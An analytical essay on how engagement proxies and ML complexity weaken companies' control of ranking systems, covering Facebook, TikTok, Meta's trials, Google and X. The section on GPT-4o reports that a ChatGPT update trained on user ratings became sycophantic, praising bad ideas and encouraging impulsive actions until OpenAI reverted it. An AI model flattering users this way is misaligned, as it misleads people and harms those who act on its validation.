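In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". The public reason was well-being. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* recounts research suggesting that talking with friends on social media could be good for people, while scrolling passively might make them feel worse. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would count the interactions that people themselves reported as meaningful, and that it had surveyed a panel of thousands in this way for years.

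Facebook relied on two guesses when it ranked posts to improve users' well-being. The first, inferred from earlier studies of active and passive use, was that meaningful interactions improve well-being. The second was that software could recognise a meaningful interaction from comments, reactions and reshares. Facebook never published an evaluation of whether users' well-being improved.

The company also had a commercial reason, which emerged in 2021 when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to reporters and regulators. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service. Facebook designed its remedy without fully understanding the decline. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied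 it but "never really figured out" its cause, though they settled on the spread of professional video as a likely part of it.

Facebook accepted a large drop in one short-term metric as part of the change. Zuckerberg told investors that a related update, which showed people fewer viral videos, had cut time on Facebook by about 5 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. But the company was more worried about comments and reshares at the time, and Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that interactions began to recover after the 2018 change.

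### Points for comments, reshares and anger

According to the Journal, the formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and thirty for a significant comment or reshare. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Leaving those adjustments aside, suppose the model predicts that a photograph of a new baby will get 200 likes, 20 "love" reactions and 5 significant comments. It scores 200 + 100 + 150 = 450. A post insulting a political party is predicted to get 40 likes, 30 "angry" reactions and 25 significant comments, so it scores 40 + 150 + 750 = 940. The formula gives significant comments the same weight whether people are conversing or quarrelling, and the insult ranks far higher with fewer than half as many predicted interactions.

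Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member who warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and of more spam, abuse and clickbait. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that by 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. At least on this point, someone at Facebook understood the system well enough to predict the effect of a change.

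The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight on emoji reactions did far more to promote posts that people loved. It adds that weighting these reactions above likes was sensible because they are rarer and a stronger sign of interest. Both points are fair, and they show that the popular picture of a formula built to reward rage is misleading. But Facebook ranks individual posts, and the total for each emoji across the site does not determine which posts rank highest. If angry reactions cluster on a small share of posts, those posts can rise a long way even though anger is rare overall.

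### What publishers and parties did in response

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that divisive material was doing best under the new formula. One example was a BuzzFeed post about things that white people say, which had drawn thousands of comments and shares. Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because they drew comments and reactions. One Polish party's social media team told the researchers that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the algorithm.

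A publisher and a political party independently described the same incentive, and the point values show that it existed. Both had reasons to complain, however. Peretti's business was affected by the change, and the party had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for its own negativity, which might have increased anyway as elections approached. A/B tests miss changes in what people post in response to an incentive, so Facebook could learn of this one only after the launch, by asking the people who write the posts or by tracking what they wrote.

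The company's initial ignorance is easy to excuse, but its later conduct is harder to excuse because its researchers had described the problem in writing by 2019.

### Repairs that Facebook adopted, delayed or refused

The angry emoji is the clearest case. Facebook reduced its weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020, about three years after the early warning. According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Some of those who resisted the change had wrongly expected it to reduce engagement, so part of the delay came from misjudging its effects. Facebook had control of the weight throughout, since engineers only had to change a number.

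Facebook's formula boosted posts that the model predicted people would reshare in long chains, from friends to friends of friends. Staff found that removing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. After meeting with Zuckerberg that April, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions).

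Facebook was thus judging a repair to the metric by its effect on the metric. This closely matches the premise that people come to select repairs by metric, except that in Christiano's story they do so because they can no longer work out a repair by thinking. Stepanov's team had worked one out, tested it and explained why it should help, but the company, or at least Zuckerberg, was unwilling to accept the loss. Facebook did cut the general weight on reshares that year, and in August 2021 it announced wider tests of ranking political posts with less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share them.

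An earlier proposal, called "Sparing Sharing", had a similar outcome. Engineers wanted to reduce the influence of extremely active users, whose many likes, comments and shares give them more weight than other users. Policy staff objected that this would treat enthusiastic users unfairly. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that Zuckerberg approved the proposal with its weighting cut by 80 per cent, and asked the team not to bring him something like that again. The fairness objection had some merit, since a charity volunteer may post as often as a political agitator. But Zuckerberg's response weakened the correction and made staff less likely to propose another.

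Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed some partisan divisions growing decades before Facebook existed. That is true, and the experiments on live feeds give little reason to think that one formula transformed people's political attitudes. But his reply does not address the staff's narrower finding that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers had noticed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, replied more relevantly that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that Facebook employs a team to find and limit the abuses. The team did find abuses, but it struggled to get its remedies launched at full strength.

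These papers come from one company, and a whistleblower concerned about harm selected them. They cannot show how much the formula increased anger on Facebook, because nobody compared the whole platform with and without it.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. The company published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The update made several changes to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

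A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so OpenAI's engineers had reason to think the ratings would help. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Say the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a share w of the total weight, the scores are

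honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one when w is below one third. At w = 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer scores 0.72, so training favours flattery even though neither reward has changed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, and it later called this the wrong decision.

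OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

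This is a clear proxy failure, and OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The correction worked because the company had kept a usable old version, could switch to it quickly and was willing to do so. Afterwards it said that it would treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, which would let human judgement override the metric. The episode is limited evidence that such failures get corrected, because this flattery was so blatant that people outside the company were mocking it within a weekend. A version half as flattering might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

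Later reporting suggests that a longer-term metric, such as how often users return, would not have caught the problem. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (The New York Times, November 2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that users in the A/B test preferred the flattering version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff who tried it by hand for a "vibe check" found it too eager to please, but the company gave more weight to the A/B test results.

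In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said that it looks at whether they return each day, week or month, as a sign that the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had warned staff of severe competition, and that an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Better answers could produce such a rise, but the same kind of metric had favoured the flattering version six months earlier, so the company needs its veto to remain effective when the goal is hard to reach.

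### TikTok and the weight of viewing time

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that TikTok appeared to have broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms. The Commission is concerned that a person who watches or likes a few videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more of them, and may end up in what it calls a rabbit hole. Its officials told reporters that they had deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips in which people show what they eat in a day. One such clip is harmless, but hundreds in a row may harm a viewer, particularly a vulnerable teenager.

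The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk and that its measures against it do not work. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports officials' view that TikTok's "dispersion" technique, which is meant to space out similar videos, is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The button stops working because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something, according to the full press release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes at length.

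An example with invented figures shows how that could happen, since TikTok has not published its own. Suppose one tap on the button takes 2 points off the score of every diet video, and each diet video the user watches to the end adds 0.5. Watching four fifteen-second diet videos, which takes a minute, would cancel the tap. Any system that learns continuously from viewing and only occasionally from the button is liable to behave like this unless its designers make the button's effect last.

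The Commission wants TikTok to change the feed's design, for example by relying more on what users explicitly say they want and no longer using viewing time as an indicator. It also wants controls that are easier to find and regular testing of the algorithm. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives people direct and intuitive control, in a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The company can now inspect the evidence and reply. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

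Removing viewing time as a signal would eliminate the proxy itself, which none of the fixes Facebook adopted did. But most people tap far less often than they watch, so the feed would have less data to use, and a new user who had liked nothing would get a rather random selection. Explicit preferences also fail in some of the cases that worry the Commission most. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos, and a feed that followed the request would cause the same harm. Limiting repetition would probably help such users more than interpreting their wishes more accurately.

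When the Commission's Henna Virkkunen says that users cannot easily escape a rabbit hole, she means that they cannot steer their own feeds. TikTok may still be able to steer the whole system well, unless it has tried hard to reduce repetition and failed.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk report that TikTok filed for 2025. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of certain permitted videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm well-being. It rates the broader category containing this risk as medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. But the lower rating rests partly on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed, and the videos in Concentrated Content break no rule. TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, and it judges its tools for users by how many people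 adopt them. Isola argues that the right measure is how often and for how long people still receive harmful sequences. TikTok has in effect chosen proxies that could improve even if those sequences stayed as long as before.

Better data may exist. Martin mentions an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, that describes a control group of about 10 per cent of users. The company withheld from this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't establish whether the changes would have saved him, but a control group of that size could show their average effect on users, which TikTok's public report leaves out. Withholding a feature as a test can also put users at serious risk when the feature is a protection.

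The Commission's evidence also has gaps. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot tune their systems to pass. The secrecy protects the test from Goodhart's law, but it also means outsiders cannot check the results or work out how many users fall into rabbit holes. The officials also said that other platforms have the problem and that they were looking beyond TikTok. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children.

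### Time spent, milestones and sessions

American courts have forced executives to explain their metrics under oath. In Los Angeles, a woman named in court as Kaley sued over the harm she said Instagram and YouTube had done her as a child. When Zuckerberg testified in February 2026, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned him about an earlier statement to Congress that Instagram did not give employees goals for increasing the time people spent on it, and produced documents that seemed to contradict that statement, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the documents set goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

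Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have such goals but had dropped them. In a deposition for a separate trial in New Mexico, which Fortune (2026) also covered, he agreed that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals and said the company had concentrated on other metrics since some time in 2017. In Los Angeles he said Meta now focused on "utility and value".

Lanier then showed the jury a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. In another document, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that short videos had pushed time spent to record levels and that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok. Zuckerberg told the court that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against its competitors, according to KQ2, a local television station. He disputed that the milestones were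 goals, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

It is awkward for Meta that a metric it had supposedly stopped pursuing by 2018 appeared in its plans four years later, even though a forecast is not a target and any firm would want to know how its rivals are doing. The testimony about milestones does not establish whether time spent was a goal, but a record of launch decisions would. It would show whether Instagram regularly approved changes that people valued more but that cut the time they spent. If it did, time was only a gauge; if it usually rejected such changes, time was a goal, whatever the company called it.

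The most specific evidence about current metrics came from Tennessee's trial against Meta in the summer of 2026. Instagram's top data scientist told the jury that the company seeks more "sessions" by teenagers, meaning separate visits to the app, and not more raw time. He admitted that time had also been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. The two are closely connected:

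daily time = sessions per day × minutes per session

A teenager who opens the app 12 times a day for 4 minutes each time spends 48 minutes on it. If the company raises the number of visits to 15 and their length stays the same, the total rises to an hour, even though no team had a goal for time spent. The total would stay at 48 minutes only if the average visit fell to 3.2 minutes.

Bing's engineers chose the same metric, sessions per user, because satisfied people come back to a search engine. That reasoning applies poorly to a social app, because someone opens a search engine with a question in mind but may open Instagram because of a notification or out of habit during a lesson. A rise in sessions or retention may therefore reflect either usefulness or habit.

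Meta would need a good measure of unwanted use to distinguish it from use that people want. A former Facebook safety executive testified that the company's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. That would be a gap in understanding, but a company with Meta's resources could probably narrow it if it wished.

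Witnesses disagreed about whether Meta had a financial reason to protect users. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. One would expect this from Ngo's argument about firms that pursue sustainable growth, and the angry emoji repair did not reduce activity. But Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a jury in Oakland, California, that the company put profit ahead of safety by focusing on how often and for how long people used its products, and that it makes no money from people who step away. Both men may be right about different repairs, since removing abuse can please users and advertisers, while helping a teenager put the phone down deliberately reduces use.

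Such help isn't necessarily hard to build. The designer who released infinite scroll in 2006 told the Tennessee jury that he had needed fewer than ten lines of code to add a delay that broke its grip, according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. His small program doesn't show how well a delay would work on Instagram. But if the obstacle were a loss of technical control, one would expect engineers to describe failed attempts. The trial evidence is mostly about what Meta chose to pursue.

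In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July. The verdict concerns one person's injury, and it covers features such as autoplay as well as ranking, so it cannot be used to estimate the average effect of optimising for engagement.

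Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states. The settlement ended the Oakland trial in its second week, so no jury will decide the states' main claims. The sum is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Two days later, Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*, reported that Tennessee's case had also ended in a settlement. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing, so the payment is weak evidence of whether the accusations were true.

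The terms are more informative about control. Meta agreed to a hard cap on daily time for children, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limits on features such as like counts. It is unlikely to have promised a hard cap it could not enforce. But the terms Ortutay lists do not change the metric Instagram uses to judge its own changes. Under a cap of an hour a day, a team with a goal for sessions could still meet it by turning 12 five-minute visits into 20 three-minute visits.

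## Engineers' accounts of systems they cannot explain

In most of the disputes that company records reveal, staff knew what was wrong with a metric and argued about what to sacrifice to fix it. Engineers also describe cases where everyone wants a fix but nobody knows where to make it. They often blame technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the work a team creates for itself later by taking a shortcut now. Like borrowed money, the debt may be worth taking on, but the work it creates compounds over time.

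Sculley, Holt and colleagues argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning systems take on technical debt especially easily, because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary programs plus others that come from learning from data. Many of these additional problems lie in the connections between parts, so engineers can inspect every part's code and still miss them. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, wrote from experience and offer few measurements, so their paper is better evidence of how the problems arise than of how common they are.

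### How separate parts become tied together

Changing one input to a learned model changes how the model uses the others. For example, a feed's ranking model might use a viewer's age, past likes and the time of day. If engineers start counting likes differently, the next round of training will also change how heavily the model relies on age and time, even though the engineers left those inputs alone. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", the phrase that Steinhardt borrowed.

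Whole models can become entangled too. Say a video site averages two models' forecasts of watch time. Each has a typical error of 1 minute, and the errors are unrelated, so they partly cancel:

error of the average = √(1² + 1²) / 2 = 0.71 minutes

Engineers then improve one model by giving it the data that the other already uses. Its typical error falls to 0.9, but the two models now tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.8:

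error of the average = √(0.9² + 1² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1) / 2 = 0.90 minutes

One model is better, and the site's forecasts are more than a quarter worse.

Teams in a hurry create another dependency between models when they build one to correct another. If the site's main model overestimates by five minutes how long people will watch sport, the sports team might train a small model to subtract five minutes from its forecasts, and a colleague might add a further correction for live matches. When the main team later removes the error, every sports forecast will be five minutes too low, so the improvement will look like a mistake in an A/B test. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They recommend training the main model to handle the exceptions itself, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

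The sports team knew whose forecasts it was using, and the main team could have found out who was using them. Often nobody keeps track of who uses a model's predictions. A feed team might log its predicted probability that a post will get a comment, and the notifications team might start using that log to alert people about any post that scores above 0.02. A year later the feed team halves all these predictions and doubles their weight, which leaves the feed unchanged. The number of notifications falls sharply, and the feed team has no reason to suspect its own change. Sculley and colleagues call the notifications system an undeclared consumer. Access controls prevent the problem, but without them, engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is easiest to get.

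Two systems can also affect each other without sharing data directly, because the same people use both. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews, and a change to either affects what people click on in the other. On a video app, the feed might get better at finding cookery videos. Viewers who have seen enough of them ignore notifications about cookery, so the notifications model sends them notifications about football instead. They open some of these, and the feed learns from that as well. People now see more football, although neither team has done anything about it. Engineers at a company may first have to discover such a loop, whereas the researchers who simulated feedback loops had built the loop themselves.

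### A gain this week and a cost next year

A launch review compares a change's benefit with drawbacks the company can already see, such as added computing time. Dependencies between parts cause problems later, often for another team. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a shop that adopts new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model to ease the transition. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. They are no longer necessary, but the model still relies on them, so its predictions for older products suddenly go wrong.

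Engineers are also tempted to add inputs that improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose a feed team adds the number of friends who have commented on a post, and watch time rises by 0.05 per cent. The model starts to rely on friends' comments where it used to rely on likes. The next year another team redesigns the comment button, and comments fall by half. That team could have predicted the fall, but not that the feed would get worse as a result. Each input added for a small gain increases what engineers must know to predict the effect of the next change.

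The number of possible interactions between changes grows much faster than the number of changes. Five hundred launches form 124,750 pairs that might interact, and a company that tests each launch separately has tested almost none of those pairs. Engineers add to the problem when they leave old experiments in the code behind switches, since 20 on/off switches allow more than a million combinations of settings. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

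There is no good measure of technical debt. Sculley and colleagues warn that a team's speed is no evidence of low debt, because moving quickly often creates more of it. A company that selects changes by metric can therefore measure the gain from a change precisely, but not the complexity it adds. Sculley and colleagues suggest asking how precisely a team can measure the effect of a new change, and how soon a new colleague can become useful. Engineers can also remove each input in turn, check whether anything gets worse, and delete the inputs that make no difference. The researchers think this will happen only if a team rewards deletion as much as accuracy.

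Later accounts from companies describe similar trouble. Instagram's engineers lost track of their models until they built a central register. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the ranking code that X published in August 2026, reports that the code contains a complete alternative scoring method that is switched off. An unused method does no harm by itself, and Instagram's register shows that better tools can restore some lost understanding. Neither account measures whether engineers today predict the effects of their changes any worse than engineers did in 2015.

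### The Facebook ranking fault

Facebook "downranks" some posts, lowering their scores so that fewer people see them, without deleting them. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly marked as misleading were getting up to 30 per cent more views worldwide, when the system should have been downranking them. Heath reported in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), citing a leaked internal document, that the engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

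During those months Facebook also failed to downrank probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which it had just promised to stop recommending after the invasion of Ukraine. The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. That figure presumably counts views for which the protection may have failed, not views of harmful posts.

The fault had entered the system in 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years, which largely explains why it was hard to find. When a metric jumps, engineers naturally suspect whatever they launched last, but here the faulty code was two years old. Something else must have set it off, though Heath does not identify what. The surges also ended without any repair, so if an engineer had reversed an unrelated change just before a lull, the reversal would have seemed to work.

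Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected "inconsistencies" on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary rises in internal metrics, and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. His statement is compatible with a 30 per cent rise in views for the worst accounts. If their posts normally make up 0.2 per cent of all views, that rise would take them to 0.26 per cent and hardly change a company-wide total. A stable total is therefore poor evidence that little harm occurred.

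This one fault is too little evidence for the conclusion in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) that Facebook had outgrown its managers. Sahar Massachi, who once worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told Heath that bugs are inevitable in a system that large, and worried more about how anyone outside the company would learn of them. Osborne called the cause a software bug, and programs without machine learning have those too. Still, the episode is better evidence of lost control than most of what the court cases produced. Facebook was trying to reduce views of posts it had already identified, and for about five months it could not reliably do so. Throughout that time it could still use the blunter remedy of deleting posts that broke its rules.

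### Google's preference for signals that engineers can adjust

Some engineers choose simpler designs so that they can find such faults. The best evidence comes from the 2025 remedies phase of the US government's antitrust case against Google. The exhibits include notes of two calls between Google engineers and an expert witness, James Allan. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim explains that engineers "hand-craft" almost every signal in Google's search ranking, so that if anything breaks, they know what to fix. A signal is a number that describes a page, such as how well it matches the query or how trustworthy its site is.

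Hand-crafting does not mean guesswork. For most signals the engineers fit a curve to data on page content, clicks and the judgements of human raters, and occasionally they choose the curve's midpoint themselves. In an invented example, a signal might turn the t seconds that people typically spend on a page into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (t − 30)))

A page where people stay for 60 seconds scores 0.95, and one where they stay for 10 seconds scores 0.12. Suppose engineers notice that good pages giving the time in Tokyo rank too low because readers need only 10 seconds on them. They can move the formula's midpoint from 30 seconds to 10 for such queries, which raises those pages' score to 0.5. Anyone who reads the formula can see how the change will affect the score.

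Another senior Google engineer, Pandu Nayak, demonstrated how the company traces faults. According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak typed a query and opened an internal window that listed the ten results with their scores on each main signal. Engineers can compare any two results. If page A scores 3.0 for relevance, 1.0 for quality and 0.9 for clicks, and page B scores 2.6, 2.1 and 0.5, then B ranks higher, with a total of 5.2 to A's 4.9, because of its quality score. If B turns out to be a scam, the engineers know to check the quality signal first. They also design each signal so that a higher value always moves a page in the same direction.

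The two engineers described several repairs. Companies called content farms once paid students 50 cents an article to write thousands of pages that would attract searches, and Google set up a team to develop quality measures that would favour better pages. An early signal compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked on it, which favoured links already at the top until an engineer corrected for position. When reporters found that the top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened came from a denier, Google changed its ranking to put reliable pages first. A readable design apparently helped engineers correct these failures, though it had not prevented them.

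This evidence has an obvious bias. Google's lawyers took part in both calls, and Google was resisting remedies that would have forced it to share data with competitors. An engineer who stresses how much skilled work goes into the signals, and how easily rivals could copy them, helps Google's case. Kim also said Microsoft's heavier use of machine learning made its search engine harder to fix, but this is one competitor's opinion of another. Neither engineer gave figures for how long repairs take.

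The design takes a lot of labour. Google values signals it can explain but has not kept to the design entirely, evidently because it wants better results. Kim made an exception for RankBrain and DeepRank, two learned systems. Nayak said that engineers could break DeepRank's output down into parts resembling the traditional signals, and that combining both kinds of signal gave better results than using the traditional ones alone. He added that Google was rethinking its search engine from the ground up, with a larger role for language models.

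### X's learned model and hand-set weights

X relies much more on learning. In the documentation of its ranking code, X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", and it relies on a single large network instead. X expects this to simplify its data pipelines, which is plausible because deleting an old product number cannot break a model that has no hand-built inputs. The network also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so an engineer who reruns it on a single post should get the same score.

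The published code does not support the stronger claim that a learned model now does the ranking by itself. On 13 August 2026 X released the weights it uses to rank posts, which Antipov (2026) lists in a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. People chose these weights, and they also chose to multiply the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 and the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625.

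Readers quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The weights apply to probabilities, and the average probability of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like. This correction also reveals a weakness of fixed weights, because their effect depends on a model that keeps changing. Imagine that the model gives an insulting post a 5 per cent chance of a like and 1 chance in 10,000 of a report, which is high for a report. Counting only these two actions, the post scores

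0.5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0016

If retraining halves the predicted chance of a report, the score becomes

0.5 × 0.05 − 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0133

The post now scores eight times as much, although nobody has changed a weight. Sculley and colleagues warned about this in 2015, noting that a threshold set by hand may no longer be valid once the model updates.

X's engineers can see which predicted action raised a post's ranking, much as Google's can see which signal raised a result's, but they have more difficulty explaining why the model predicted that action. If the model predicts an unusual number of replies to a scam, no table lists the reasons, and the engineers must test altered inputs, retrain the model or add a rule on top. Outsiders have the same difficulty. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes a researcher who argues that X's owner no longer needs programmers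 to write a political slant into the code, since a model trained on reactions can learn that anger keeps people on the site. Nobody can confirm or refute this by reading the code, but audits of what people see could test it.

X's publication record also calls for some caution. Social Media Today notes that X released only part of its code in 2023 and never updated it, despite its owner's promises. Google's and X's designs also differ less than their engineers' descriptions suggest, because Google uses learned signals and X uses hand-set weights. Google can trace more of its errors to a cause but must maintain more than 100 basic signals. X has fewer inputs to maintain but less information to explain a wrong prediction.

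### Control without an explanation

OpenAI returned to an older GPT-4o, and Facebook changed the weight of the angry emoji, without anyone needing to understand how a model worked internally. Reversing a launch works well if engineers know which launch to reverse, the old version still runs, and surrounding parts of the system do not yet depend on the new one.

Engineers who do not know which launch caused a fault can search for it. If one of 1,000 launches causes a steady fault, and engineers can switch off any half of the launches for a group of users, each test rules out half of the remaining candidates. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At a week per test, the search takes ten weeks and requires no theory of the fault. But it fails if the fault comes and goes, as Facebook's did, because engineers cannot tell whether a week without the fault means that they switched off its cause.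 The search can also mislead when two launches cause the fault only in combination, or when the launches left on will not run without those switched off.

Even when engineers know which change caused a problem, it is hard to remove once other systems depend on it. By the time the main team in the sports example wants its old model back, the corrections may fit the new one. The team would then have to reverse the corrections too, along with whatever undeclared consumers have built on them. The longer a company waits, the more useful changes it loses along with the bad one. Facebook could presumably have removed its fault by rolling back to 2019, but it would also have lost two years of other work.

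A holdout does not solve this, because engineers have to set it up before they know what will go wrong. X's code can withhold a fixed share of posts from particular viewers, but the blogger found that share set to zero by default. X may run holdouts in other ways.

Changing a weight is quicker, but its effect is harder to predict than it looks. The code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* points out that this did not mean the posts' reach grew by the same factor. The increase could have been smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post, and only an A/B test could have measured it.

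X seems to steer its algorithm by repeated adjustment. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's AI-assisted reading of successive releases, lists five values for the weight on "not interested" between August and early December 2026: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two increases were exactly 10 per cent each, which looks more like trial and error than calculation. Mick concludes that "not interested" now hurts a post more, which is true relative to replies but not relative to likes. The weight on likes rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so at equal probabilities one "not interested" outweighed 86 likes at the start and 79 at the end. Mick is a weak source and X has not explained the changes, but the arithmetic shows how easy it is to misjudge a single adjustment.

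Steering of this kind can work without any explanation of the system, just as a person can set an unfamiliar shower to the right temperature. It requires measuring the result reliably and seeing the effect of each adjustment before making the next. If the water takes a minute to warm up, an impatient person turns the tap too far. A ranking team that changes a weight every month may likewise overshoot if the people who write posts need three months to adapt, because each change comes before the previous one has had its full effect.

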